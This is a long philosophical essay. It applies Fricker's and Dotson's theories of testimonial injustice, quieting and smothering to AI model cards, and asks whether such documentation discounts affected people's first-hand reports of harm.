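# Testimonial Quieting, Testimonial Smothering and Model Cards: Whether AI Documentation Discounts Affected People's Reports of Harm

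## What is a report of harm, and what is a model card?

A model card is a short standard document that developers publish alongside an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It sets out what the model is for, how well it did in tests and where it falls short. A report of harm is a person's or group's first-hand account of damage they say an AI system did to them. A card and a report about the same system can seem to disagree. In an invented example, a woman says that the face-recognition gate at her workplace keeps rejecting her, that she has clocked in late eleven times because of it, and that the guards have begun to treat her as an intruder. The developer's model card gives the system an accuracy of 98%.

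Both statements can be true. Suppose the developer tested the gate on 1,000 people who all had a right to enter, and each made ten attempts. At 98% accuracy, the gate wrongly refused 200 of the 10,000 attempts. If those refusals fell evenly, a typical person was refused once in fifty tries and hardly noticed. But the average would be the same if all 200 refusals fell on twenty people, whom the gate turned away every time. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, a critique of how the AI field uses standard tests, point to experimental evidence that an average score can hide weak performance on a category with few examples in the test. They expect the same to hold for demographic groups. No accuracy figure, however finely broken down, covers the eleven late arrivals or the behaviour of the guards.

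A manager who has both the complaint and the model card may still treat the card's number as settling the matter. Philosophers have terms for people whom others wrongly disbelieve, but whether those terms apply here depends largely on whether the disbelief is wrong.

### Testimony and credibility

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone something, in or out of court, so that they can come to know it on the speaker's word. Most of what anyone knows about history, science or other people's lives comes this way. Philosophers dispute the exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes one influential account, by C. A. J. Coady. He requires that the statement be evidence and that the speaker offer it as evidence, that she have the competence or credentials to speak truly on the point, and that she address people who need evidence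 on an open question. Jennifer Lackey requires only that the speaker reasonably intend to convey the information through what she communicates.

On Coady's definition, someone who thinks the woman unqualified to judge a face-recognition system can conclude that she has not testified at all. (She is plainly competent to say that a gate did not open for her, but she may not be able to say why.) On Lackey's definition, she has testified, and the listener must decide whether to believe her. Lackey's looser definition suits this subject better because a listener's low opinion of a speaker cannot stop her account from counting as testimony.

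A model card is also testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a 2002 report by the UN Population Commission as an example of group testimony, even though no single member had the evidence for everything in it. By the same reasoning, a developer testifies when it publishes a card, since few readers can rerun the tests and most take the developer's word for the results. So the manager is weighing one party's word against another's, though the developer's word, unlike the woman's, is backed by a procedure that other people could in principle repeat.

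The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* divides the credibility a listener grants a speaker into two judgements, one about her competence and one about her sincerity. A speaker suffers a credibility deficit when people believe her less than her knowledge and honesty warrant, and has a credibility excess when they believe her more than that.

Philosophers disagree about how far a listener should believe a stranger by default. Reductionists hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that the listener may believe what people say unless there is a good reason to think it false or unlikely. On the non-reductionist view, the manager should start by believing the woman, and the question is then whether "98%" is a reason to doubt her. The arithmetic above suggests that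 it is a weak reason, because an average over a thousand people is very little evidence of whether one of them has constant trouble.

### Fricker's account of testimonial injustice

*Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of the philosopher Miranda Fricker's book on the ethics of knowing (Fricker 2007), gives the standard account of what goes wrong when prejudice produces a credibility deficit. Its main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a young Black man, Tom Robinson, stands trial for raping a white girl. His lawyer proves that the attacker led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been useless since a boyhood accident. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker insists that the jurors really do disbelieve him, rather than privately thinking him innocent, because prejudice has affected their judgement. As a result, he cannot pass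 on to them what he knows about that day.

From this she defines the central case of testimonial injustice as "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit", in which the listener believes the speaker too little because of a prejudice about the speaker's social identity. A deficit without such prejudice does not count. Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks up a colleague, mistakes him for a medical doctor, and gives his views on moral theory less weight than they deserve. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker says the philosopher has made an unlucky mistake but done him no injustice, even if the mistake came from a hopelessly careless web search.

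The gate case is harder to judge than the trial because the measured evidence appears to count against the woman, whereas the physical evidence at the trial supported Robinson and the jury disregarded it. A manager who sends her away may therefore simply have misread an average. By Fricker's standard, that would be a credibility deficit but not an injustice, unless he misread it more readily because of who she is.

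In the same chapter, Fricker gives a less famous example that is closer to the subject. She imagines the referees of a science journal who have a dogmatic prejudice against a research method, so that authors who use it get less credibility than they should. She counts this as a real testimonial injustice, but calls it "incidental" because the prejudice does not affect those authors in court or the job market, as racial prejudice affected Robinson. She calls the injustice "systematic" when the prejudice affects people across different parts of their lives. Someone who distrusts first-hand accounts as a kind of evidence, whoever gives them, resembles the referees. In practice the distinction could blur, because people who can offer only their own experience, and no test data, may often face other prejudices already. Fricker opens the chapter with a line from the screenplay of *The Talented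 Mr Ripley* that combines distrust of a kind of evidence with prejudice against a group of people. An older man dismisses a young woman's correct suspicion of murder by saying "there's female intuition, and then there are facts", though Fricker thinks he may well mean it kindly.

Fricker treats only credibility deficits as the core wrong. She argues that credibility is not in limited supply, so one person's excess need not reduce anyone else's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the criticism of her on this point as effective. The criticism matters a great deal for documents because, when a listener has to choose between two conflicting accounts, believing one more means believing the other less. A manager could then wrong the woman by giving the card too much credibility, even without thinking ill of her.

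Black feminist writers described these wrongs long before Fricker did. Anna Julia Cooper wrote in *A Voice from the South* (1892) that "One important witness has not yet been heard from" in America's argument over race, meaning the Black woman. In *Resisting Epistemic Oppression*, Rogers (2021) relays Patricia Hill Collins's warning against crediting Fricker with theorising these wrongs first.

### What a model card is

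Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wrote that whoever releases a machine-learning model should also release a one- or two-page record covering matters such as its intended uses, test results and ethical considerations. Their main demand was for disaggregated evaluation, in which developers report results for each group instead of one average. This directly addresses the problem of the twenty people at the gate, provided that the developers think of the right groups and have test data that distinguishes them. Large AI developers now also publish longer documents, usually called system cards, with their new models.

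Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for AI practitioners, other model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, people with some knowledge of machine learning, and "impacted individuals", who might use a card to understand a system that affects them or to pursue a remedy. They acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of the people who write it, and they thought it unlikely that standardisation would soon prevent misleading cards. They therefore presented the card as one tool among several, alongside outside audits and better ways of collecting feedback from users.

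The proposal for model cards grew out of reports of harm. Developers had released models with systematic errors that, according to Mitchell and colleagues, came to light only after the people affected described their experiences. Their example is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that computer-vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, among other groups. Unlike Buolamwini, most people whom a gate turns away are not in a position to measure such errors.

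### Who is affected, and who reports

An affected community consists of the people on whom a system is used or whose lives it changes, whether or not they are its customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, gives a similar definition in *Appendix A* of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The definition covers every individual, group, community or organisation that an AI system affects directly or indirectly, including through decisions that others base on its output. These people need not interact with the system. NIST defines end users separately, as those who use a system for specific purposes. The wording may change, because the White House told NIST in July 2025 to revise the framework, though the changes it ordered concern misinformation, diversity policy and climate change.

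At the workplace gate, the employer is the customer. It chose the system, pays for it and can cancel the contract, so the developer has a commercial reason to listen when it complains. The guards who operate the gate are end users. The woman stands in front of the camera for the employer's purposes, and she may be able to avoid it only by leaving her job. One person can hold several of these positions, as when someone pays for a chatbot and says that it harmed her. But a developer with excellent customer support can still ignore people in the woman's position.

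The workers who build the system, including those who write and label its training and test data, can also report harm. Branford and Kraft describe much of this work as precarious, with low and unstable pay, isolation and psychological distress. These harms are serious, and the workers' accounts of them are testimony. But they come from building a system, while the woman's complaint is about its use, and a remedy for one kind of harm may do nothing for the other. A worker who warns that the gate will fail on certain faces is instead giving a professional judgement about harm to other people.

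A report of harm is a first-hand account of damage that people say an AI system did to them. News stories and statistical studies do not qualify, though they may contain such reports. Calling something a report of harm does not mean that it is true. The first-hand condition excludes a lot of what the public hears. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of how people and companies respond to AI harms, found that the general public drove the outcry in 70 cases, affected users in 28 and advocacy groups in 16. Companies answered with denials, justifications or apologies, and in many cases the affected people got no other public response.

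### The question in two parts

The omission question is whether model cards and similar documents leave testimony out. The discounting question is whether the presence of such a document makes people believe testimony less. These are separate questions, but critics of AI documentation can easily treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

A researcher can check whether model cards omit first-hand accounts of harm by collecting cards and counting the accounts in them. If she finds none, there are possible ordinary explanations. A card runs to a page or two, the company may keep complaints in another file, and a card published on the day of release describes a version of the model that has not yet had time to harm anyone. The absence of accounts also doesn't show how a reader of the card will treat the next person who complains.

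A card that contains no testimony can even help the people who complained. One of the two sample cards that Mitchell and colleagues drew up describes a system for scoring how "toxic" an online comment is. The card includes no users' accounts, but it does include test results showing that the system's first version did poorly on comments containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", which is consistent with what some users had already found. Anyone who had doubted those users would have had reason to believe them more after reading the card. Conversely, a developer could quote complaints at length in a card, put "98%" beside them, and leave readers surer than before that the complainants were mistaken.

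Evidence about discounting has to come from readers. The obvious test would give two groups of people the same complaint, show only one group the card, and compare how far each believes the complainant. Only a loss of confidence greater than the card's evidence justifies would count as a credibility deficit. If the card reported thousands of attempts by people very like the woman at the gate, with hardly any refusals, it would be reasonable to have somewhat less confidence in her account. Branford and Kraft give a reason to suspect that readers lose more confidence than they should. They argue that a test score, which records a limited technical performance, comes to serve as public evidence of something much larger, such as "safety". But their argument is conceptual and about scores in general, and they did not measure how seeing a score affects a complainant's credibility.

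The omission question is also further from the theory of silencing than the discounting question is. In 2011 the philosopher Kristie Dotson distinguished testimonial quieting, where an audience fails to recognise a speaker as a knower, from testimonial smothering, where a speaker cuts her own account short because the audience seems unable to take it in. Researchers on algorithms have begun to use both terms, as in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026). Both concern what passes between a speaker and an audience, so a blank space in a document is neither. Connecting it to either one takes a further argument about how the document affects its readers or people who might otherwise have spoken.

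## What do testimonial quieting and testimonial smothering mean?

Dotson coined both terms in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), a paper about how members of oppressed groups lose the chance to pass on what they know. Her interest in the subject began long before she became a philosopher. In an interview for The Feminist Wire's *Feminists We Love*, she recalled that her family became homeless when she was fifteen. She went to live with her father, while her mother and baby sister lived in their car. She tried to tell people what the family needed, but "they didn't know how to listen", and eventually she stopped talking. She said that some of her silence was forced, some was coerced, and some was the best option. The forced silence roughly matches testimonial quieting, and the coerced silence roughly matches testimonial smothering.

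### What a speaker needs from an audience

Dotson adopts the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby's account, on which communication succeeds only with reciprocity, meaning that the audience must understand both the speaker's words and what she is doing with them. If a neighbour says that the steps are icy and her listener takes this as a remark about the weather, he has understood her words but missed the warning. She can speak more plainly, but she still depends on him to recognise that she is warning him.

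Dotson uses the term epistemic violence for an audience's failure to do its part in communication because of what she calls pernicious ignorance. Joly Chock and Matheson's *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* quotes her definition of it as a "refusal, intentional or unintentional, of a hearer to communicatively reciprocate". "Refusal" is an odd word for something people can do unintentionally, and Dotson uses "failure" instead in her own paper's abstract.

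Dotson starts from reliable ignorance, which follows predictably from a gap in what a person or group has the means to know. Suppose a town planner has never used a wheelchair and does not notice which kerbs are too high for one. This does no harm while he is out for a walk. But if he is in charge of the pavements, and takes wheelchair users' reports that they cannot cross the road as grumbling about convenience, his ignorance harms them, which makes it pernicious. For Dotson, whether ignorance is pernicious depends on the context, including the social position and power of the people in it.

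Fricker's testimonial injustice requires prejudice, but Dotson's account covers the planner even if he has none against the people he misunderstands. However, it gives less help in deciding how much he is to blame. It also doesn't cover one-off errors like that of Fricker's philosopher, who took an ethicist for a medical doctor, because no lasting gap in his knowledge made the mistake predictable.

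### Testimonial quieting

Dotson's idea of quieting rests on the strong claim that a speaker cannot offer testimony at all unless her audience recognises her as a knower (quoted in Warman, 2021, *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*). The audience learns nothing from a quieted speaker on either Dotson's definition of testimony or Lackey's looser one, but on Lackey's she has still testified, while on Dotson's the audience has prevented her from testifying.

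Dotson's example is Black women in the United States. She draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who argued that demeaning stereotypes of Black women, such as the devoted servant or the welfare mother, stop other people from seeing them as knowers. Listeners hold these stereotypes before a woman speaks, so she gains little by speaking more clearly or bringing better evidence.

*The Unlevel Knowing Field* (Bailey, 2014), a commentary on Dotson's later work, describes a real case that fits testimonial quieting, although Bailey uses Fricker's term, testimonial injustice. In 1991 Anita Hill, a Black law professor, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas had sexually harassed her. Bailey writes that the committee, all white men, were so sceptical that they never called the witnesses who could have corroborated her account. One senator insinuated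 that she was a "scorned woman". Senators also had political reasons to believe or disbelieve Hill, so it is hard to tell how much of their scepticism came from politics and how much from a failure to see her as someone who knew what had happened to her. But her words are on the record, and anyone can compare them with the response.

### Testimonial smothering

Smothering may leave no words to compare, since the speaker trims or withholds her own account. Dotson still calls it coerced, because the state of the audience pushes her into it.

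People hold their tongues for many reasons, some as trivial as wanting a long conversation to end. Dotson describes three conditions that mark out smothering:

- The content of the testimony is unsafe and risky.
- The audience demonstrates to the speaker that it is not competent to receive that content.
- The incompetence follows, or appears to follow, from pernicious ignorance.

Testimony is unsafe if an audience can easily fail to understand it fully, and risky if the misunderstanding could lead to false beliefs that cause social, political or material harm. A lecture on theoretical physics is unsafe for most audiences but hardly risky, because misunderstanding it seldom harms anyone.

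Dotson uses a physics lecture to explain competence. Testimony is accurately intelligible to an audience that can understand it and can also notice when it has not understood. A layman who knows little physics and follows only a third of the lecture can still be a good audience if he recognises which parts he has not understood. Testimonial competence is the speaker's positive assessment that her audience has both abilities.

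One of Dotson's two main examples comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote in 1991 about violence against women of colour. A Black woman whose partner beats her may keep quiet because she expects outsiders to treat her story about one man as proof that Black men are violent. Her testimony is unsafe because outsiders could easily make this mistake, and risky because the mistake would harm Black people in general. The ignorance behind the mistake is pernicious because it helps to silence her. According to Crenshaw, people of colour must weigh the danger of reinforcing such distorted perceptions against the need to address violence in their communities. Dotson notes that only some African Americans reason this way, and adds that the silence often harms the victims.

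The other example comes from Cassandra Byers Harvin's 1996 magazine article "Conversations I Can't Have". A white woman asked Harvin how raising Black sons was any different from raising white sons. From someone who wanted to know, the question would have been a good start, but the woman's tone implied that Harvin was "making something out of nothing". She did not know about the difference and assumed there was none, so she could not notice that she had failed to understand. According to Joly Chock and Matheson, Dotson traces this ignorance to the woman's social position and thinks that continuing the conversation would have been harmful as well as fruitless. The harm is harder to identify here than in Crenshaw's case, where a specific false belief threatens a specific group.

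Warman describes smothering as the result of a speaker expecting her testimony to be quieted. This fits Harvin's case, since she had good reason to think that the woman would dismiss her, but it fits Crenshaw's case badly. The outsiders feared by the woman in Crenshaw's case might believe everything she said about her partner, even too eagerly, and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. A speaker can therefore have reason to smother her testimony even when she expects people to believe her.

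### Does the audience have to be incompetent?

Harvin could judge her listener by what the woman said and how she said it, but someone deciding whether to tell anybody about a violent partner may have no particular listener to judge. Philosophers disagree about what the audience must have done before this person's silence counts as smothering.

On Joly Chock and Matheson's reading, the audience only has to seem unable to understand, so a listener who would have understood perfectly can still cause smothering by giving the wrong impression. Warman treats competence more as a set of skills that the listener has or lacks. He thinks Dotson requires the audience to *demonstrate* its incompetence in order to rule out speakers whose doubts are unreasonable. But he finds this too strict, and adopts an amendment from an unpublished paper by N. Beecroft, under which the audience's failure to demonstrate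 competence can be enough.

On Dotson's original wording, keeping quiet in front of a stranger is smothering only if the stranger has shown that he cannot be trusted with the story. Beecroft's amendment shifts the burden of proof, so that he has to show that he can be trusted. Most people with dangerous information do wait for that evidence before they speak. But almost no stranger has provided it, so any cautious silence would count as an injustice unless the speaker's expectation that he can't be trusted also had to be reasonable, given what she knows about people like him.

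Lee (2021), in *Anticipatory Epistemic Injustice*, takes the strict view of smothering and argues that it leaves out a separate wrong, anticipatory epistemic injustice. This occurs when people withhold, water down or distort their testimony because of the difficulties they expect from giving it. Lee gives three examples. Some people do not report religious experiences for fear of prejudice, whether or not their intended audience is prejudiced. Some gay people do not come out, and some people with a mental illness do not disclose it, partly out of a shame that persists even among supportive friends. In interviews with survivors of rape and incest, some of the women blamed themselves for what had happened, perhaps to feel some control over their lives. The interviewers had asked for their accounts and were willing to listen, so Lee does not consider them an incompetent audience.

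The replies to Lee depend on what Dotson requires for smothering. Bayruns García (2021), in *On Anticipatory-Epistemic Injustice and the Distinctness of Epistemic-Injustice Phenomena*, argues that Lee's phenomenon may not be distinct from smothering, for reasons that Goetze sets out in *Anticipation, Smothering, and Education*. In both phenomena, the structure of society makes an audience less likely to receive the testimony properly, and the speaker cuts or withholds what she would have said. Dotson also never requires the speaker to judge her audience accurately, so smothering can occur even with a sympathetic listener, if everything around the speaker suggests an unsympathetic one. Bayruns García still thinks philosophers should keep Lee's concept, because in his view distinctness matters less than whether a concept helps people find remedies.

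Goetze answers that smothering is one species of anticipatory injustice. The argument relies on a survivor of sexual assault who spoke to West Coast LEAF, a Canadian legal charity. The man who assaulted her was a man of colour, and she did not want to be the one who put him behind bars. An apology would have been enough for her. Goetze argues that a survivor in a case like hers may fear speaking because she expects people to believe and understand her perfectly, which would lead to a criminal process she considers unfair. Like the woman in Crenshaw's closely similar example, she keeps quiet partly to protect men of colour. But an audience that learned to listen better would remove only the reason for silence in Crenshaw's example, so the distinction is worth keeping by Bayruns García's own test of usefulness for remedies. Even Goetze's wider concept excludes students who stay silent in class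 from anxiety or timidity alone, because the bad consequences a speaker expects must come from her marginalised position.

### Whether silence can be justified

A woman who smothers her testimony leaves her listeners ignorant of something true, but Joly Chock and Matheson conclude that she does not wrong them. They classify her silence as epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's enquiry without consulting them, partly for the good of their beliefs. The standard example is a court that keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jury. The record is accurate, but jurors tend to read too much into it, so they are more likely to reach the truth without it. Similarly, a woman who says nothing about her partner protects her listeners from a false belief about Black men. Joly Chock and Matheson grant that her main aim is to protect Black men from the stereotype, but reply that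 she achieves this by protecting her listeners from the false belief.

Joly Chock and Matheson argue that such paternalism is permissible if it meets two conditions from the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij. The person interfering must have evidence that makes it highly likely that the interference will improve the beliefs of everyone affected, and her reasons concerning belief must not conflict with her other reasons, such as moral or practical ones. They say that smothering always meets both conditions. In their view, the audience has demonstrated its incompetence, so the speaker can reasonably expect it to respond badly, and all her reasons favour silence.

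That last claim does not fit their own example. A woman whose partner beats her has a powerful reason to speak, because she needs help, and Crenshaw describes people of colour as having to weigh one interest against another. Her reasons conflict, so the argument from Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions fails. The conclusion may still be right, because his conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and because Joly Chock and Matheson have a simpler argument. A duty to speak would require people to give testimony that adds to the injustice they are already suffering, and it is hard to believe anyone has such a duty. Even if she is permitted to stay silent, her silence can still do harm, especially to her.

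### Smothering in the clinic

Warman writes about an institution, health care, and asks why so many women who have suffered domestic violence do not tell the doctors and nurses who treat them. In older studies, about two-thirds did not disclose it, while a 2015 paper suggests that practitioners identify only 5% of patients with such a history. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if a third of these women disclose the violence, practitioners should identify more than 5% of them. By either figure, though, most of these women go unnoticed.

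Patients start at a disadvantage whatever they have to say. Warman reports other philosophers' arguments that practitioners may take an ill person's distress as a sign of irrationality, or find her less credible because she includes medically irrelevant details. He also cites Lauren Freeman's claim that staff can wrongly give ultrasound images more weight than a pregnant woman's account of what she feels. He adds that patients do not always know their own condition best, so staff are sometimes right to prefer the scan.

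Warman then takes Dotson's conditions in turn. Plenty of evidence shows that disclosure is risky. In a 1998 study by McCauley and colleagues, on which he relies heavily, women often worried that a practitioner would blame them for the abuse. One compared going to hospital over domestic violence to visiting a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, where "the doctors look at you like you're dirty". A third of the women kept quiet for fear of what their abusers would do. Mothers feared that staff would examine their children for sexual abuse. In another study, immigrant women in the American Midwest avoided support organisations because they feared deportation.

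Only some of these fears fit Dotson's account, which requires the listener to misunderstand the speaker. A doctor who blames the patient has misunderstood her, but one whose intervention leads to another beating or to deportation may have understood her completely. The second kind of fear belongs with Goetze's survivor rather than Crenshaw's example. Warman recognizes this difficulty and treats his account as a sympathetic extension of Dotson's, in which a listener's contempt and later actions can smother testimony, as false beliefs can. The extension is reasonable, but his figures therefore cannot show how much of the silence is smothering in Dotson's original sense.

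The evidence of ignorance among staff is more direct. In a study of 275 nurses, 92% said that women from middle- and upper-class backgrounds were unlikely to experience domestic violence. Another nurse said she looked for a shy, quiet patient with a dominating companion, which would miss victims who do not fit that description. A review of research on why practitioners do not ask about abuse found that 68.2% of the publications mentioned factors such as a lack of knowledge, education or training, and 63.6% mentioned a lack of resources to follow up an answer. Some practitioners feared that asking would open "Pandora's box". Warman suggests that patients may interpret this reluctance as a sign not to speak. This can happen without any hostility from staff, although one nurse did say "I don't have time to hear a 30-minute story about it" and then reproached herself for it.

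Half of the women in the study by McCauley and colleagues said that posters or brochures about domestic violence were enough to reassure them that they could disclose. These materials change what a patient expects of a doctor without making the doctor more competent, which fits the view that smothering depends on how competent an audience appears. The result also supports Beecroft's amendment, since these women seem to have assumed that practitioners would not welcome the subject until a poster or brochure suggested otherwise.

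Warman's overall argument is an inference to the best explanation, and he acknowledges its gaps. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain. Some women do not recognise what is happening to them as abuse, so they have no testimony to smother. He also admits that, although many nurses clearly held stereotypes about victims, it is harder to show that patients kept quiet because they expected those stereotypes.

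### Epistemic oppression and why it lasts

In *Conceptualizing Epistemic Oppression* (2014; translated into French by Colette St-Hilaire as *Conceptualiser l'oppression épistémique*, 2018), Dotson argued that some ignorance is much harder to shift than the nurses', which looks curable with training. Epistemic oppression is persistent exclusion that hinders people from contributing to knowledge. Dotson sorts it into three orders according to how much would have to change to end it, an idea she takes from the management scholars Jean Bartunek and Michael Moch. She illustrates the orders by adapting Plato's story of prisoners who have been chained in a cave since childhood and know the world only through shadows on the wall.

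In a first-order exclusion, people apply a sound standard badly. Dotson imagines the prisoners in a row, with a baseless prejudice that those further to the left are less credible. Everyone already agrees that credible people deserve belief and only has to apply that principle properly, so the minimum cure is reform, not revolution. Reform is still difficult, because the prisoners on the right have epistemic power, the ability to settle what counts as knowledge and whose claims others take seriously, and would have to give some of it up. The prisoners on the left are in the best position to refute the prejudice, but the prejudice keeps others from listening to them. Fricker's testimonial injustice is a first-order exclusion, and quieting seems to be one too.

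Second-order exclusions arise when the shared language and concepts are insufficient. Suppose some shadows are visible only to the prisoners on the left, and the common language has no words for them because it developed around what the prisoners on the right could see. The whole group needs new concepts, which fairer judgements of credibility would not supply. Bailey's examples are "sexual harassment", "date rape" and "marital rape". Before women coined and spread these terms, they had no exact public language for what was happening to them. People with epistemic power have little incentive to learn new concepts, because the old ones work well for them. Dotson cites her own 2011 paper among the sources on second-order exclusion, so smothering does not fit neatly into the first order.

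In the third order, people who can move about the cave bring the prisoners food, always from the right, and the prisoners hear them talking. The prisoner at the far left is therefore the only one who has never heard a voice on her left. She realises that her experience is unique and takes it as a sign that the cave is larger than it looks. She can say so clearly in the common language, and the others may have no prejudice against her. But what she says conflicts with so much of what they believe that they laugh at it or call it senseless, dangerous or a lie.

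Dotson explains their reaction by the resilience of epistemological systems, meaning people's whole way of knowing, including their habits of thought and assumptions about what is possible. She borrows the term from ecology, where resilience is how much disturbance a system can absorb before its structure has to change. A way of knowing can absorb a great deal. It works well enough on most days, so one odd report gives people little reason to doubt it, and they always have several explanations that leave everything else in place, such as that the speaker is confused. They also have to use their assumptions to examine those same assumptions. The philosopher José Medina calls the extreme case meta-blindness, in which people can't detect that they are unable to understand certain things. Meta-blindness is the failing the white woman showed with Harvin, extended to a whole society.

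Dotson does not regard resilience as a defect, because people who rebuilt their picture of the world after every surprising report would never learn anything and could not even tell that something important had changed. She therefore calls third-order oppression "irreducible", meaning that its main obstacle is how systems of knowledge work. The other two orders persist mainly because of who has historically held power. She concedes that enormous social and political power might help against all three, and that all three could be described as forms of resilience as long as people remember that the obstacles differ. Rogers rejects Dotson's division and holds that social and political power cannot be separated from epistemic power. Bailey accepts the division but finds Dotson's remedies too intellectual. She argues that if a group cannot use its own concepts to see that they are inadequate,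 poetry, song or prayer may succeed where further argument fails.

Dotson says that she is clarifying the concept of epistemic oppression, not trying to prove that it exists. This caution matters most for third-order exclusion, because a rejected claim looks much the same from outside whether the audience can't see past its assumptions or the speaker is wrong. The inventor of a perpetual-motion machine, for example, also meets disbelief and ridicule, and can also say that physicists can't see past their own system. Dotson defines epistemic exclusion as an *unwarranted* infringement on someone's ability to contribute to knowledge, so anyone who alleges it needs some reason, apart from the rejection itself, to think that the speaker knew something or at least deserved a proper hearing.

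## Where can a report of harm enter a model card?

The template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards has nine sections, and the developer writes all nine. None is specifically for reports of harm, but two are broad enough to include one, and complaints could influence what goes into several others. Mitchell and colleagues describe the list of sections as neither complete nor exhaustive, and say that developers may adapt it to the model, its context and its readers.

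| Section | What goes in it | Whose evidence it is | Could a first-hand report go there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, where to send questions or comments | The developer's | No, but the contact address is somewhere to send one |
| Intended Use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | The developer's | Only indirectly, as the reason for a warning |
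| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance, and how the developer identified them | The developer's, often from earlier research | Only indirectly, as the reason for listing a factor |
| Metrics | Measures of error, decision thresholds, uncertainty | The developer's | No |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, any filtering | That of the people who collected and labelled the data | Only indirectly, as a new test case |
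| Training Data | The same details for the training data, or basic facts if the data are secret | That of the people who collected and labelled the data | No |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | The developer's tests | No |
| Ethical Considerations | Risks, possible victims and safeguards, in free text | The developer's, perhaps with an outside board or community | Yes, but no prompt asks for one |
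| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns, missing groups and further tests, in free text | The developer's | Yes, but no prompt asks for one |

The contact address under Model Details is the only part of the template that invites outsiders to respond. The template's summary describes it as "where to send questions or comments about the model", but the longer description suggests only an email address where people can ask for further information. That suits a curious engineer better than the woman whom the workplace gate keeps turning away. The template doesn't ask the developer to keep a record of what people send, answer it, or change the card because of it. Neither of the proposal's two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for the system that scores how "toxic" a comment is, gives a contact address.

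The Ethical Considerations section has more room for such a report. Its prompts cover the risks that may come from using the model, who might be harmed, and how likely and severe the harm would be. A developer that cannot determine these should write that it considered them and that they remain unknown. The developer answers these prompts with a forecast, whereas someone the model has already harmed can report what happened. The closest the guidance comes to requesting such a report is a suggestion to mention, if possible, any review by an external board or testing with a specific community. People in that community could describe what went wrong for them, but a developer could follow the suggestion by writing only that the testing took place.

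The "Caveats and Recommendations" section is for any concern that the other sections don't cover, so a developer could quote a complaint there and still follow the template. But its prompts are about further tests, groups missing from the test data and the features of an ideal dataset, rather than complaints.

In the sample cards, neither free-text section describes anyone's experience of harm. Under Ethical Considerations, the smile detector's card notes that the faces belong to celebrities, and the toxicity card lists its team's values, such as inclusivity and privacy. The smile detector's caveats warn that the test did not cover race or skin type, which an earlier study had linked to unequal error rates. Buolamwini co-wrote that study after face-recognition systems had failed to detect her own face, so her experience reached the card only through the error rates the study measured.

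### How complaints can shape the tests

A complaint can influence a card without appearing in it. Under Factors, the developer lists foreseeable things that could change the model's performance and explains how it identified them. Reports from several people would be a proper basis for listing a factor, but the developer may not test every factor it lists. The smile detector's card lists race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as possible factors because of known problems with similar systems. Its results cover only age and gender because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the rest. The template does include a prompt for developers to explain such gaps.

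The Metrics section matters to the woman at the gate because a single accuracy figure combines wrongful refusals with wrongful admissions. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people watching may care most about missing someone, while the people being watched may care most about false alarms. They recommend that the card list every type of error and explain which ones the developer prioritized and why. The woman could learn from such a card that the developer had accepted more wrongful refusals in order to keep strangers out, though only she would know how a wrongful refusal affects her.

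A reported failure can become a test case in the Evaluation Data section. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a model for a workplace with a very uniform staff should also be tested on a second set of images that may be harder for it, such as pictures of elderly people or people from outside the usual workforce. The same section covers filtering, which can hide failures. If a developer uses face-detection software to remove pictures without faces, and the software misses some people's faces, pictures of those people are also removed from the test.

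Mitchell and colleagues had a good reason for building the card around tests. They compare AI with two older fields in which people got hurt before anyone ran the right test. Car-safety testers began using dummies modelled on women's bodies only after researchers found that women suffered serious head injuries more often than men in real side-on crashes. Drugs that companies had tested only on men led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration told companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender. If developers publish a similar breakdown with each new model, they may find an error before it has harmed enough people to produce a pattern of complaints. Mitchell and colleagues think the team behind the toxicity scorer might have found its problem with words such as "gay" sooner if cards had been standard practice.

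This is persuasive for errors that a test can reproduce, but it doesn't help with the guards' treatment of the woman at the gate. Turning a complaint into a score also loses information. The toxicity scorer's card shows low scores for the first version and better ones for the fifth, but someone who reads only the card cannot tell that users had noticed the problem, or that they were right. That omission matters because a record that users were right before is one of the better reasons to believe them next time.

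Mitchell and colleagues want developers to update the card whenever they release a new model, but the template has no field for harm that people report between releases. It does ask for a version number, partly so that readers can match known bugs to the right version, but this works only if someone keeps a list of bugs elsewhere.

An affected person could still use a card to support her complaint, as Mitchell and colleagues hoped when they named impacted individuals among its readers. If the card gave a high error rate for people like her, or warned against using the system at entrances, she could show it to her manager, but she would first have to understand it. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) asked ten experts in areas such as machine learning, language technology and ethics about the standard format. One thought cards looked like "a summary of an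 academic paper". Another called the card fantastic for an engineer but was unsure what the engineer's client needed, and a third complained of jargon.

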